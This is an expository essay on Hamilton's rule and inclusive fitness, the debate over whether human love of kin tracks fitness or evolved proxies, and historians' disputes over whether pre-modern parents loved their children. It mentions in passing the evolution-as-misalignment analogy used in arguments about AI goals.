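# Love of kin and inclusive fitness: what human family investment shows about evolved motives

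## Hamilton's rule and the question about human motives

People disagree about what natural selection shaped humans to care about. On one view, humans care only about proxies, such as sex and sweet food, that correlated with reproductive success in the past but no longer reliably do. Others point to people's love for their children and other kin, which looks much closer to what selection favours. The disagreement has spread from biology into arguments about what goals AI systems will develop.

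Both sides rely on a theory of how helping relatives could evolve. Biologists who study social behaviour mostly describe natural selection in terms of genes, although the same process is usually pictured as a contest between organisms, in which the faster gazelle leaves more young. A gene comes in alternative versions, called alleles, and selection is the difference in how well those versions survive and multiply over the generations. An allele becomes more common if its effects lead, on average, to more copies of it in the next generation, no matter whose body carries them. The zoologist Dawkins (1979) pointed out in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* that a gene "for" helping means only a version whose carriers help somewhat more than carriers of the alternative do.

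### Relatedness and inclusive fitness

Parental care fits this picture easily, since children carry their parents' genes. The English biologist Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, recognized that the same reasoning applies to other relatives. A full brother is as likely as a child to carry a copy of any given gene, so a gene that makes its carriers help their brothers can also spread, even if it somewhat reduces the carriers' own reproduction. With very few exceptions, earlier mathematical models did not allow a trait to evolve if it was on average bad for its bearer.

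The key quantity is relatedness (*r*), the probability, above the population average, that two individuals share a gene by recent common descent. A parent has two copies of each gene and passes one to each child, so every link between parent and child halves this probability. If two people share more than one recent ancestor, the probabilities through each ancestor add up.

| Relative | Route | *r* |
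|---|---|---|
| Parent or child | one link | 0.5 |
| Full sibling | 0.25 through the mother plus 0.25 through the father | 0.5 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 through the one parent in common | 0.25 |
| Grandchild | two links | 0.25 |
| Nephew or niece | a full sibling's 0.5, halved | 0.25 |
| First cousin | 0.0625 through each of two grandparents | 0.125 |

Hamilton used relatedness, *r*, to widen the old notion of fitness. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own reproduction and through its effects on relatives. To calculate it, Hamilton started with the offspring an individual produces, subtracted whatever was due to help or harm from others, and added the individual's own effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by *r*. A nephew therefore adds to his uncle's inclusive fitness only if he is alive because of the uncle's help, such as being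 fed by him.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a gene for helping when *rB* > *C*, where *r* is relatedness, *B* is the recipient's gain in reproduction and *C* is the helper's loss. The gain must therefore exceed 1/*r* times the loss, which is twice the loss for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling and eight times for a first cousin. Hamilton wrote that if genes strictly determined behaviour, nobody would die to save one other person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight cousins.

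### A rescue, worked through

Suppose a man can pull a relative out of a river. If he does nothing, the relative will certainly drown. If he goes in, the relative will certainly live, but he has a 20% chance of dying himself. Each of them, if he survives, can expect to have two more children.

The rescuer's expected loss, *C*, is 20% of two children, or 0.4. The relative's gain, *B*, is two children. *rB* is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 for a brother, 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for a nephew, and 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 for a first cousin. Only the cousin's value is below 0.4, so at these odds selection would favour a tendency to try to rescue brothers and nephews, and would work against a tendency to try to rescue cousins. When both people can expect the same number of children, that number cancels out and the highest risk worth taking is *r*, which is 50% for a brother, 25% for a nephew, and 12.5% for a cousin.

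People in the same family seldom have equal prospects, however. Biologists call the number of future offspring expected of an individual of a given age and condition its reproductive value, and a change in that number can reverse every verdict above. Let the brother in the river be 65, with an expectation of 0.1 further children, while the rescuer still expects two. Now *rB* is 0.05 against a cost of 0.4, and the rule no longer favours the rescue. Or let the rescuer be a woman of 44 who can expect 0.1 further children, and let the person in the water be her eighteen-year-old cousin, who can expect two. Her cost is 0.02 and *rB* is 0.25, so the rule favours a rescue that it ruled out before. Nobody's relatedness has changed in either case. (The figures leave out what either person might still do for other relatives, which for a woman near the end of childbearing can be a good deal.)

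Reproductive value can also rise with age. Where many infants die, a fifteen-year-old can expect to have more children than a newborn, who may not survive childhood. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had discussed the case of a drowning child in 1955. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, the second of the two 1964 papers, Hamilton noted that Haldane had not asked whether a gene loses more copies when an adult dies than when a child does.

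Help between relatives also often goes mainly one way, even though relatedness is the same in both directions. An uncle and his nephew, for example, are each related to the other by 0.25. Hames (2015), in *Kin Selection*, a review of the human research, describes help as flowing mainly from grandparents, aunts and uncles down to the young, and attributes the direction to reproductive value. An animal that has finished breeding is the extreme case. It has no future offspring to lose, so even a small benefit to slightly related neighbours is enough for selection to favour helping them. Hamilton cited work by the zoologist Blest on moths that fits this well. A predator that finds a camouflaged moth gets better at finding others like it, whereas a predator that tastes a brightly coloured, foul-tasting one learns to leave the rest alone. After breeding, a camouflaged moth therefore helps its neighbours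 by dying early and a foul-tasting moth helps them by living on, and the lifespans Blest measured differed in that direction.

Hamilton's rule can favour giving all help to the closest relative rather than dividing it in proportion to *r*, with a nephew getting half of what a son gets. Dawkins had once written something like the proportional version, but he retracted it in 1979. If each mouthful of a cake does the same good whoever eats it, the closest relative should get the whole cake. Sharing makes sense only if further mouthfuls do less and less good to someone who has already eaten, and exact proportionality would require special assumptions about how fast the benefit declines. A will that splits an estate 4:2:1 would therefore not confirm the rule, which is also compatible with leaving everything to one daughter.

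Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued in 2010 that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", and 137 researchers signed a rebuttal. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) traced much of the disagreement to two definitions of *B* and *C*. If they are fixed payoffs, the rule is exact only when separate effects add up. If they are statistical averages across a population, the rule is always true but less useful for prediction. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, reports agreement that the classical rule works where effects on fitness are linear and independent, and derives a family of more general rules that includes it.

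### Two misreadings

Any two humans share more than 99% of their DNA, and the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn concluded in 1978 that the whole calculation was therefore misleading. If strangers carry nearly all of the same genes, it was unclear why selection would favor helping brothers in particular.

Relatedness measures only the chance of a genetic match above the population average. Take a gene for which 99 of every 100 copies in the population are version A and one is version B. If a carrier of A helps a random stranger to have more children, about 99 in 100 of the extra copies will be A, so A's share of the population does not change. Hamilton called this part of the benefit the diluting effect, because it adds genes in the ratio in which the population already has them. Help can change that ratio only if the recipient is more likely than a stranger to share the helper's version, as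 relatives are because of their recent common ancestry. A random copy from a stranger matches a helper's A 99% of the time, and one from a full sibling matches it 99.5% of the time. For B, the figures are 1% and 50.5%. In both cases the sibling's chance of a match is halfway between the stranger's chance and 100%, which is what *r* = 0.5 means.

Dawkins made the same point without arithmetic. In a population of universal altruists, who help anyone at some disadvantage to themselves, a few kin altruists, who help only close relatives, will spread. Their help goes disproportionately to other kin altruists, while universal altruists help both types alike. For the same reason, a few universal altruists fail to spread in a population of kin altruists, so the theory does not depend on a gene being rare.

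The other misreading is that animals must calculate relatedness. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins objected that many languages have no words for fractions and that hunter-gatherers often do not count past three, and asked how animals could work out that a first cousin's relatedness is one-eighth. Dawkins replied that a snail grows a shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms. A biologist may need mathematics to describe the result of selection, but an animal needs only a habit that produces roughly that result, such as feeding whatever squawks in its nest. Cuckoos seem to exploit a habit of this kind. In *The Psychology of Human Kin Recognition*, Park, Schaller and Van Vugt describe people as having similar if-then responses, such as treating someone they grew up with as kin, alongside what they know of their family trees. These responses can operate outside awareness,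 and they are sometimes wrong.

### Why a motive evolved and what it aims at

Hamilton's rule concerns why a tendency to help kin might exist, which is a separate question from what the helper wants. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* uses the usual terms, which are ultimate explanation for why a behaviour exists and proximate explanation for how it works. Appetite, for example, evolved because food keeps a body alive long enough to breed, but a hungry person just wants to eat.

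Evolutionary altruism is easy to confuse with altruistic motives because biologists define "altruism" by its effects on reproduction, regardless of feelings. Dawkins gave the example of a lioness with a gene for bad teeth. She chews slowly, so the rest of the pride gets more of the kill, and if the others are close relatives, the gene might spread. It would technically be a gene for altruism, though it need not involve any kindness. Conversely, if selection favoured mothers who love their children for the children's own sake, those mothers really do love their children, and the evolutionary origin of that love does not make it a disguised interest in genes.

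People can also mistake a motive for an evolutionary cause. West, El Mouden and Gardner include this error in *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (2011). Their example is the claim that selection favours cooperation because people are disposed to cooperate, which is circular because the disposition is what needs explaining. In *Nociones erróneas sobre la evolución de la cooperación*, García Landa (2010) quotes the example in an advance summary.

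In the second 1964 paper, Hamilton summarized the theory by writing that an individual "will seem to value" others' fitness according to their relatedness in that kind of situation. The word "seem" leaves the motive open. The reference to a kind of situation matters just as much, because selection acts on a tendency's average results. Suppose that for many generations four in every five of the children a person grew up with were full siblings and the fifth was unrelated. The average relatedness of a childhood housemate would then be 0.4. A gene that made its carriers take a 20% risk of death to save anyone they grew up with would satisfy Hamilton's rule and spread, even though one rescue in five went to a non-relative. Relatedness would explain why its carriers cared about their housemates, though they would not have relatedness in mind.

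A gene whose carriers could also pick out the outsider would do better, and Hamilton expected selection to sharpen discrimination wherever a reliable clue existed and mistakes were harmful. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for two or three days after hatching but drive them off by the end of the first week, about when chicks start to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognize their own young within four days, but noddies, which nest in trees, never do. Hamilton admitted that some observations were awkward for the theory. For example, emperor penguins that have lost a chick are eager to foster another.

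So the rule is compatible with quite different motives. A mother who gets up in the night might want this particular baby to be well, or she might want descendants, or she might be responding to a face and a smell that in the past nearly always belonged to her own child. In an ordinary family, any of these motives would get her out of bed. They lead to different behavior only in unusual cases, such as when a hospital sends a mother home with someone else's baby, or when a man meets his full brother for the first time at forty.

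## Three views of what love of kin shows

Researchers who study evolution or families have drawn three conclusions from human love of kin. Some hold that human motives track fitness fairly closely, so that people behave roughly as if they were trying to spread their genes. Others hold that people act on motives that served fitness in the past but may not serve it now. A third group, mostly cultural anthropologists, holds that people create kinship through care, shared food and custom, and that genealogy determines much less about who counts as kin than biologists suppose.

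### Motives that track fitness

The zoologist Richard Alexander was one of the first to apply Hamilton's theory to humans. In *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*, an essay from around 1980, he argued that pleasure and happiness never exist for their own sake. People enjoy certain things because enjoying them led to more reproduction over evolutionary history. On his account, people spend part of their lives accumulating resources, by growing up, gaining power and helping friends who will help them back, and then redistribute those resources to children and other relatives. He saw culture as the accumulated result of everyone who has ever lived doing this, sometimes together and often against one another.

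Alexander stated the implication for conduct this way: "I 'should' treat others so as to maximize my inclusive fitness." He put "should" in quotation marks because he meant the sentence as a description of human conduct, not as advice. Someone who acted this way would help relatives more than other people when the help was unlikely to be returned. They would also consider how the people they helped or harmed would later treat them and their relatives, and what onlookers would think. Kindness to strangers therefore fits Alexander's view if it tends to bring some benefit in return.

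He did not think that anyone consciously reasons like this. If such goals guide people, he wrote, people do not perceive them, and have even evolved to reject them when they consciously reflect on them. On this view, a mother who sincerely says that she wants her son to be happy and has never thought about her genes is not evidence against the theory, and only people's behaviour can really test it.

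The anthropologists Napoleon Chagnon and William Irons, colleagues at Pennsylvania State University in the mid-1970s, set out to run such tests on fieldwork data. Their school became known as Darwinian anthropology. *Two Decades of a New Paradigm* (Irons and Cronk, 2000) lists the questions it started with. Do people help genetic kin more than they help others, and compete with kin less? Does that tendency shape how families and villages form? Do parents influence the ratio of sons to daughters in ways that bring them more grandchildren? Is striving for status a way of having more children?

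Chagnon and Paul Bugos studied the first of these questions using a film of an axe fight in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon. Almost everyone in the village was related to almost everyone else, so nobody could simply side with kin against strangers. Chagnon had complete genealogies for the people involved. If the fighters had picked sides without regard to kinship, their average relatedness to both allies and opponents would have matched the village average. Instead, they were more closely related to their allies than the village average and less closely related to their opponents. Chagnon and Bugos also looked at ties of marriage and lineage, and did not claim that relatedness explained everything.

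In 1980 Susan Essock-Vitale and Michael McGuire ran a broader test. They checked five predictions about help, some based on relatedness and some on the exchange of favours, against fifteen studies of various societies. Of the 30 tests the data allowed, 27 came out as predicted, one went the other way and two were unclear. Irons and Cronk put the chance of doing so well by luck at roughly two in a thousand, but it would be about four in a million if each test were a fair coin toss. Neither figure means much, because the tests reuse the same five predictions and fifteen studies and so are not independent.

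These results show that people are more likely to help and ally with closer relatives. They are weaker evidence about motives, since close relatives in a small village have usually grown up together, eaten together and done each other favours for years. A Yanomamö man who backed his brother may have been responding to any of these experiences.

Alexander's claim was also one of degree. He allowed that people in modern surroundings, which are new, may pursue surrogates for reproductive success. Laws against nepotism and families scattered by work can lead people to be generous to non-relatives in ways that would once have benefited kin. In a 1979 book he wrote that culture obviously does not follow the interests of the genes precisely, but historically has done so "much more closely than we might have imagined".

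A similar argument has come up more recently among people who worry about AI. Some of them cite human evolution as a warning, because natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes and humans still invented condoms. In a 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of that argument, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that most humans still want children, have children and care for their kin. He conceded that people would spread their genes more if they used fewer condoms and more sperm banks. But he said that even in conditions very unlike those of their ancestors, people have not moved very far from behavior that spreads their genes.

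*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, a post by PavleMiha, contains a fuller version of the argument. If people wanted only the pleasure of sex, contraception would have given them all they wanted, yet a great many stop using it because they find children fun and meaningful. Couples who go through IVF skip the sex and accept great expense and discomfort for the part that passes on their genes. PavleMiha suggests this is because any line of people who cared only for sex would have died out once they worked out how to avoid pregnancy, so those who remain are descended from people who wanted families.

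One commenter replied with the example of sperm donation. A healthy man can have hundreds of children through clinics or private arrangements for little more than the cost of travel, yet nearly all men have only one or two. The commenter estimated that these men pass up a reproductive gain of more than 10,000%. By comparison, the strongest known cases of recent selection in humans, for genes that let adults digest milk, involved an advantage of about 5%.

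This is hard to reconcile with any literal claim that men maximise their fitness. It is much less of a problem for the claim that men want children, because a man may want very much to bring up a son and have no interest in two hundred biological children who are strangers to him. But such a man wants a child to bring up and cares little about having descendants as such.

### Motives that once served fitness

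The anthropologist Donald Symons thought that the Darwinian anthropologists were measuring the wrong thing. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he argued that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past and about design. It means that natural selection built the trait because it helped ancestors who had it leave more offspring. Whether individuals with the trait leave more offspring today is a separate matter, and is usually weak evidence of whether the trait is an adaptation.

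Two of his examples are medical. The lens of the eye is clearly built to focus light on the retina, and counting the children of people whose lenses focus light in front of or behind the retina would add nothing to our understanding of its function. In the case of fever, counting children could mislead. If fever fights infection, people with high fevers may well still have fewer children than people without fever, because the second group was never infected. A researcher who relied on the correlation would conclude that fever is harmful.

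Symons made the same complaint about behaviour. Chagnon had reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men who had killed someone had more children than other men of their age. Symons did not dispute the figures, but pointed out that they hardly narrow down the men's possible motives. The men might have an evolved taste for violence, or they might, like people everywhere, copy whoever is successful and strive for whatever their neighbours admire. The pattern of siding with relatives in the axe fight is also compatible with a great many motives.

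Symons's most striking case was smoking among the Efe, who hunt and gather in the Ituri Forest of central Africa and had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey found that about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a 12-hour supply. Men who smoked more owned less, and men who owned less had more trouble getting wives. According to Symons, someone who expects behaviour to serve fitness will look for a hidden benefit in the smoking, while someone who thinks that human brains evolved in different surroundings can study what the drugs do to the brain without needing to find one.

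Symons therefore regarded new surroundings as useful natural experiments. Fast food may reveal more about human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, because it separates sugar, salt and fat from the foods people used to get them from. By the same reasoning, adoption, sperm donation and DNA tests should reveal more about parental love than ordinary families do.

Symons also denied that a mind could have fitness as its general goal. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, had suggested that varied social systems might all follow from one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Symons answered that a brain with only that rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win". Such a program would also need ways of judging a position on the board. An animal likewise needs ways of reacting to what it can perceive, such as a cry or a ripe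 fruit, because it cannot perceive how many great-grandchildren an action will bring. Symons credited this argument to the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby.

He also argued, more simply, that people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They see some couples of ordinary means have very large families, but hardly anyone envies them enough to do the same. This is awkward even for Alexander's version, in which the goal is unconscious, because people's behaviour, and not just their account of it, conflicts with that goal. A defender could reply that two well-educated children may produce more grandchildren than eight neglected ones. Symons complained that Darwinian anthropologists too often answered inconvenient facts with after-the-fact guesses of this sort.

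In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer acts on motives that past selection shaped, and does not work out how to maximise its fitness now. Natural selection can only change which genes the next generation inherits. It cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation, as Tooby and Cosmides explain in a longer passage reproduced in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*.

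Yudkowsky used the phrase as the title of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds evolved when sugar and fat were scarce, and they have not changed now that both are cheap and plentiful. He wrote that anyone deliberately maximising their fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. He compared a taste bud to a screwdriver, which was designed for a certain screw but contains no trace of the designer's intention and will not change shape to fit another. He also rejected the compromise view that people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer band, because hunter-gatherers had no chocolate and people don't ask themselves what would have worked in such a band.

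The psychologist Geoffrey Miller later wrote in an online comment that psychological adaptations track "fitness affordances", things that are statistically associated with fitness. His examples were food, mates, territories, offspring and kin. On this view, love of kin, like hunger, is a response to a proxy for fitness.

Kin are a much better proxy than sugar, though. Sex used to lead to pregnancy, pregnancy to a baby, and a baby, after years of care, to an adult who might have children too. Contraception breaks this chain near the beginning, so a strong desire for sex no longer brings many descendants. The desire to see a particular child grow up safely comes in after that break, and almost nothing satisfies it except the child growing up safely. But a parent can satisfy this desire completely with one child, and a sperm donor can have many descendants without having a child to love.

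Patel's observation therefore does not count against Symons or Yudkowsky, who would also expect people in modern cities to dote on their children. When Patel raised it, Yudkowsky agreed that many people want children but denied that they want the DNA. He predicted that parents would give up the DNA for a healthier child.

Alexander and Symons are also closer than their language suggests. Irons and Cronk describe the early Darwinian anthropologists as expecting strategies that would enhance inclusive fitness in environments like those of the past, which is close to Symons's own view. Symons quoted with approval Alexander's remark that humans resemble their own domesticated animals, since both now live far from the conditions that formed them. He also passed on Tooby's point that people's behaviour since the invention of farming cannot have been too bad for their genes, because the population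 has grown so much. The two disagree about how closely to expect present behaviour to follow fitness, and about whether such a fit, where it exists, is evidence about motives.

### Kinship made by care and culture

Many cultural anthropologists thought this argument began from a mistaken premise. In a 1989 survey that Irons and Cronk cite, 82% of animal behaviourists and 74% of biological anthropologists thought kin selection was likely to be useful in studying human behaviour, but only 35% of cultural anthropologists agreed.

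Since the 1870s, anthropologists had mostly studied kinship by drawing family trees and fitting local customs to them. The American anthropologist David Schneider came to believe that this method imposed a Western idea on everyone else. Europeans and Americans think of relatives as people joined by "blood", so researchers had assumed that kinship was based on birth everywhere. Without that assumption, the people whom different societies count as relatives need not have any one thing in common. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a reassessment of this critique, quotes Schneider's 1972 conclusion that kinship was "a non-subject". He notes that many later researchers took the critique as a reason to keep their work separate from biology altogether.

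Fieldwork, especially in the New Guinea Highlands, gave Schneider's doubts some support. L. L. Langness reported in 1964 that among the Bena Bena, people become kin because they live in the same place, and do not necessarily live there because they are kin. Two years earlier, J. A. Barnes had noted that people could join a Highland group by birth, but also by using its garden land, joining in its feasts and exchanges, or helping it build houses and carry out raids.

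In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), Marshall Sahlins argued that kinship was the decisive test for evolutionary biology, and that the evolutionists had failed it. He wrote that categories of kin do not correspond to relatedness in any society. One term may cover a parent's brother, whose *r* is 0.25, and the husband of a parent's sister, whose *r* is zero. Another may cover a full brother (0.5) and a male cousin (0.125). Households mix close relatives, distant relatives and unrelated people. Sahlins concluded that who counts as near or distant varies independently of genealogy, and that these cultural categories are what organise people's conduct.

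Sahlins added that the theory could not be proved wrong. If a man helps his kin, evolutionists credit inclusive fitness, and if he helps a stranger, they credit reciprocal altruism, which is help that benefits the giver because the recipient returns it. Sahlins also considered the theory an ideology that projected the competition of the capitalist market onto nature. That same year, the American Anthropological Association debated a motion to condemn sociobiology. The motion narrowly failed, and Sahlins spoke against it because he thought it would make martyrs of his opponents.

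The evolutionists had good answers to most of this. Irons and Cronk object that nobody who understood the theory would make the prediction Sahlins derived from it. Inbreeding harms offspring, so people marry outside their close kin, and one or both spouses usually move. A woman may then share a house with a husband who is no relation and live a day's walk from her brother. The theory also explains cooperation between in-laws. A man and his sister's husband are unrelated to each other, but both are related to her children, so the children's success helps spread both men's genes.

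A word for relatives does not determine how people treat them, either. English has one of the terms that Sahlins considered so damaging, since "uncle" covers both a mother's brother and an aunt's husband, but the shared term does not seem to make English speakers love both equally. Chagnon found that Yanomamö men manipulate kin terms as a form of reproductive competition, which suggests that people can use the categories without believing everything they imply. As for the charge that no result could count against the theory, Essock-Vitale and McGuire predicted specifically who would help whom, and one of their 30 tests failed.

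Other critics disputed the ethnography. In *Kinship*, a chapter first published in 1997, Daly, Salmon and Wilson denied that nearness varies independently of genealogy in any society. Sahlins had relied heavily on E. E. Evans-Pritchard's classic studies of the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of what is now South Sudan. In *Nuer Sociality and Current Kinship Controversy*, Shapiro reviewed more of the literature on the Nuer and found their social life largely consistent with both Darwinian and ordinary Western ideas.

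So Sahlins was wrong that kin categories refute the theory of kin selection. But his critics established only that closeness correlates with genealogy, not that genealogy creates the closeness. If the Bena Bena become kin by living together, and most people who live together are also related, then kinship will correlate with genealogy even if living together is the only cause of kinship.

Maximilian Holland developed this possibility into a theory that both sides could in principle accept. In *Social bonding and nurture kinship* (2004), he set out to show that anthropologists' accounts of how people form bonds are compatible with basic biological theory, without reducing one to the other. Hamilton's rule can favour helping even if the helper does not detect relatedness, as with the childhood housemates in the earlier example, so help need not follow relatedness in every place people live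 now. Hamilton had suggested in 1964 that an animal might do well enough by being more generous near home.

Mammals are especially likely to have evolved bonds of this kind. A newborn mammal depends on whoever nurses it, and for nearly all of mammalian history that was its mother. Brothers and sisters shared a nest or nursed together. Selection could therefore favour infants that became attached to whoever fed them and whoever grew up beside them, without a more precise way of identifying kin. If an unrelated child is brought into these conditions early enough, the same attachment should form and be just as strong. On this account, an adoptive mother's love is the normal working of the human capacity for bonding, not a malfunction or an imitation.

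Holland's theory is in effect a version of the adaptation-executer view that specifies which motives people act on. Symons and Tooby could accept all of it, but they could equally suppose that people also use other kinship cues, such as a child's looks, and respond differently to stepchildren than to their own children. Schneider and Sahlins would probably have liked the theory less, because it still uses biology to explain why care creates bonds.

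### Where the three views part

All three views predict that most parents will love their children and that most people will do more for a sister than for a stranger. They differ on less ordinary cases.

| Point in dispute | Motives track fitness | Motives once served fitness | Care and culture make kin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does care follow relatedness when role and circumstances are equal? | Yes | Yes, where ancestors had some way to tell the difference | No |
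| What does the mind respond to? | Whatever leads to roughly the right result | Particular cues that went with relatedness in the past | Feeding, living together and local custom |
| What do people choose when they know that bond and genes have parted? | Mostly the genetic relative | Whatever the evolved motive aims at, which may be the bond | The bond, unless their culture puts blood first |

If a stepfather and a genetic father had the same income, the same working hours and a child of the same age, Alexander would expect the stepfather to do less for the child, after allowing for anything he gains with the child's mother by being kind. Holland would expect no difference, provided that both men had cared for the child from birth. But stepfathers usually arrive when the child is already walking and talking, often after a divorce or a death, and the child may still be in contact with another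 father. Adoptive parents differ in the opposite direction, since they have usually wanted a child for years and have had to show an agency that they are fit to raise one. Simply comparing stepchildren, adopted children and genetic children therefore cannot settle the matter, and the strength of the evidence depends largely on how well researchers can allow for these differences.

The dispute over what the mind responds to is mainly between the second and third views. Darwinian anthropologists mostly took no position, and Symons criticised them for this. Holland's position is easy to test. If men favour children who look like them, even among children they have raised in the same way, then living together and giving care cannot be the full explanation. If unrelated children who grow up in one house come to feel like brother and sister, then relatedness itself does not trigger the feeling.

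The sharpest test of what parents want is how they respond to learning the truth about a genetic tie, because until recently nobody could be sure of one. Suppose a couple learns, when their daughter is six, that the hospital confused two babies and that their genetic child lives across town. If they wanted all along to pass on their genes, they have been spending their time and money on the wrong girl and should want to exchange her. If they want this daughter to flourish, the news won't change whom they love, although they may well be curious about the other child and want to meet her.

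Even if parents exchanged the children, their decision could be interpreted in more than one way. Schneider could point out that the parents grew up in a culture that regards blood as the true basis of a family, and may have acted on that belief. Symons could say that being told "she is not yours" affects an evolved mind much as a child's resemblance to another man would have. A refusal is easier to interpret. If parents know the facts and could have their genetic child back, but keep the one they have raised, they are not aiming to spread their genes, consciously or otherwise.

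## Did parents before modern times love their children?

All of these views start from the observation that most parents love their children. In the 1960s and 1970s several historians argued that this was true only of recent Western parents. If they were right, parental love cannot be an evolved motive. The English historian Lawrence Stone dated affectionate parenting to the eighteenth century, which is far too recent for natural selection to have produced it. He also thought it had spread like a fashion, from gentry and professional families in England and America to other classes and then to countries further east.

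### The case for indifference

The argument began with Philippe Ariès's *Centuries of Childhood* (1962), first published in French in 1960. Ariès noticed that medieval painters either left children out or painted them as small adults, and concluded that medieval people did not think of childhood as a separate stage of life. In his account, children joined the adults at about seven, as soon as they could manage without a mother or nurse. Nobody kept a portrait of a child who had died, because so short a life did not seem worth remembering. Ariès attributed this to the death rate, arguing that too many children died for parents to invest much feeling in any one of them. He did not think parents were cruel, and believed that harsh discipline came later, with schools and a more closed family.

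Lloyd deMause, in *The Evolution of Childhood* (1974), called the history of childhood a nightmare and gave many examples of beatings, abandonment and babies screaming in swaddling bands. He still wrote that parents in the past loved their children, but he thought they lacked the emotional maturity to see a child as a separate person with needs of its own.

Edward Shorter went further in *The Making of the Modern Family* (1975), writing that mothers in traditional society were indifferent to the happiness of infants under two. He based this on how parents behaved. They sent babies to wet-nurses, in whose care many died, or abandoned them, often to foundling homes. They called a child "it", stayed away from the funeral and gave its name to a later baby. Shorter did allow for a "residual affection" with a biological basis, and he conceded that poverty drove some parents to abandon babies and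 that the parting hurt.

Stone reviewed Ariès and deMause in The New York Review of Books (1974) and found fault with both. He noted that wealthy Florentines of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries decorated their houses with paintings and sculptures of infants while their own babies were away with nurses in the countryside, so pictures of children are poor evidence of how people felt about them. But he agreed that most parents in history "have not cared much about" their children. He thought no parent could stay sane while deeply attached to children so likely to die. In a 1977 book he added that neglect in turn killed more children. Deaths before the age of two fell from 60% of baptisms in 1730–49 to 23% in 1810–29, and he doubted that medicine and better food could explain so large a fall unless parents had also begun to care more.

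### Whether frequent death prevents love

Stone was right that many children died. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected death rates for 20 hunter-gatherer and 43 historical samples. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) reports that, on average across these samples, about 27% of infants died before age one and 47% of children died before puberty. At that rate, a woman who had six children would on average lose about three before puberty.

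The true rates were probably higher, because many societies kept no record of babies who died soon after birth, and small bones decay quickly. Our World in Data's *Child mortality in the past* makes a rough check using population growth. Women had many children, yet the world's population grew by only 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so a large share of those children must have died before they could have any of their own.

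If frequent death made loving a child too risky, it did so for nearly the whole of human existence. That is a reason to doubt the inference, because danger makes care a waste only where care cannot reduce the danger. Human babies need years of feeding, carrying and watching. Parents who withheld care from every child because half would die would have lost most of the other half too. Volk and Atkinson regard child mortality as a serious selective pressure and discuss adaptations that would have lowered it. Parental devotion is an obvious candidate for such an adaptation.

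The dates do not fit well either. Linda Pollock's doctoral thesis, *The Forgotten Children* (1981), which she turned into the best-known reply to these historians, cites E. A. Wrigley's figures for one English parish. Between 12% and 14% of babies there died in their first year in 1538–99, 16% to 20% in 1700–49, and 12% to 15% in 1750–1837. If the death rate determined affection, parents in that parish should have been about as fond of their babies under Elizabeth I as in 1800, and coldest in the early eighteenth century. One parish may not be typical, but its figures do not show the steady fall in infant deaths that the theory requires.

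Most of the customs on Shorter's list have other explanations. Pollock argues that wet-nursing was mainly for families who could pay for it, and that husbands pressed for it because people believed sex would curdle a nursing mother's milk. Swaddling kept a baby warm and safe. Rickets was common, and parents hoped swaddling would also keep the limbs straight. As for names, the textbook *A History of Western Society* reports that the historian Edward Gibbon's father named all his sons Edward, hoping that at least one would live to carry the name.

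### Grief in diaries and court records

Pollock's main contribution was to read what parents wrote about their own children. Stone and deMause had relied heavily on advice manuals, which may have had little to do with what parents did. Her thesis used 433 texts from about 1500 to 1900, mostly diaries and autobiographies, by British and American writers ranging from a queen of England to a poor farmer. Few of them were trying to impress the public, since only 26 of the 433 had considered publication. Her 1983 book drew on 496 published diaries and autobiographies and 27 unpublished manuscripts, according to Leites (1986).

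In every century, the great majority of parents whose children died grieved deeply. Nehemiah Wallington, a London Puritan born in 1598, lost a daughter of about four. He wrote that he grieved so much that his friends could not comfort him and he broke his promises to God. His wife reproved him, saying that she gave the child back to God as freely as she had received her. Many of the people who wrote such entries believed that God only lends children to their parents and that mourning too much was a sin. The entries are strong evidence of grief because writers like Wallington were confessing to a fault.

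Two of the five sixteenth-century diarists who lost infants recorded the death without expressing any feeling, but silence in a diary need not mean indifference. One of the two, Assheton, went to the funeral and laid the baby in the grave himself. Ralph Josselin, a seventeenth-century clergyman, called his eight-year-old daughter both "it" and "a bundle of sweetness" in the same passage. Some diarists in later centuries were also silent about their feelings when a child died, and one of the coldest entries in the collection is by Evelyn Waugh, who was born in 1903. He wrote that a daughter who died soon after birth was not wanted.

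Diaries are limited evidence because only literate people kept them, and Pollock accepts that even among the literate, diarists may have been unusual. People who write about their feelings may have stronger feelings than those who don't. The encyclopedia article *Child Rearing and Childhood* concludes that how most peasants and labourers felt must remain largely conjecture. Diaries are also rare before the sixteenth century, so they reveal almost nothing about the Middle Ages, when Ariès thought parents were most detached.

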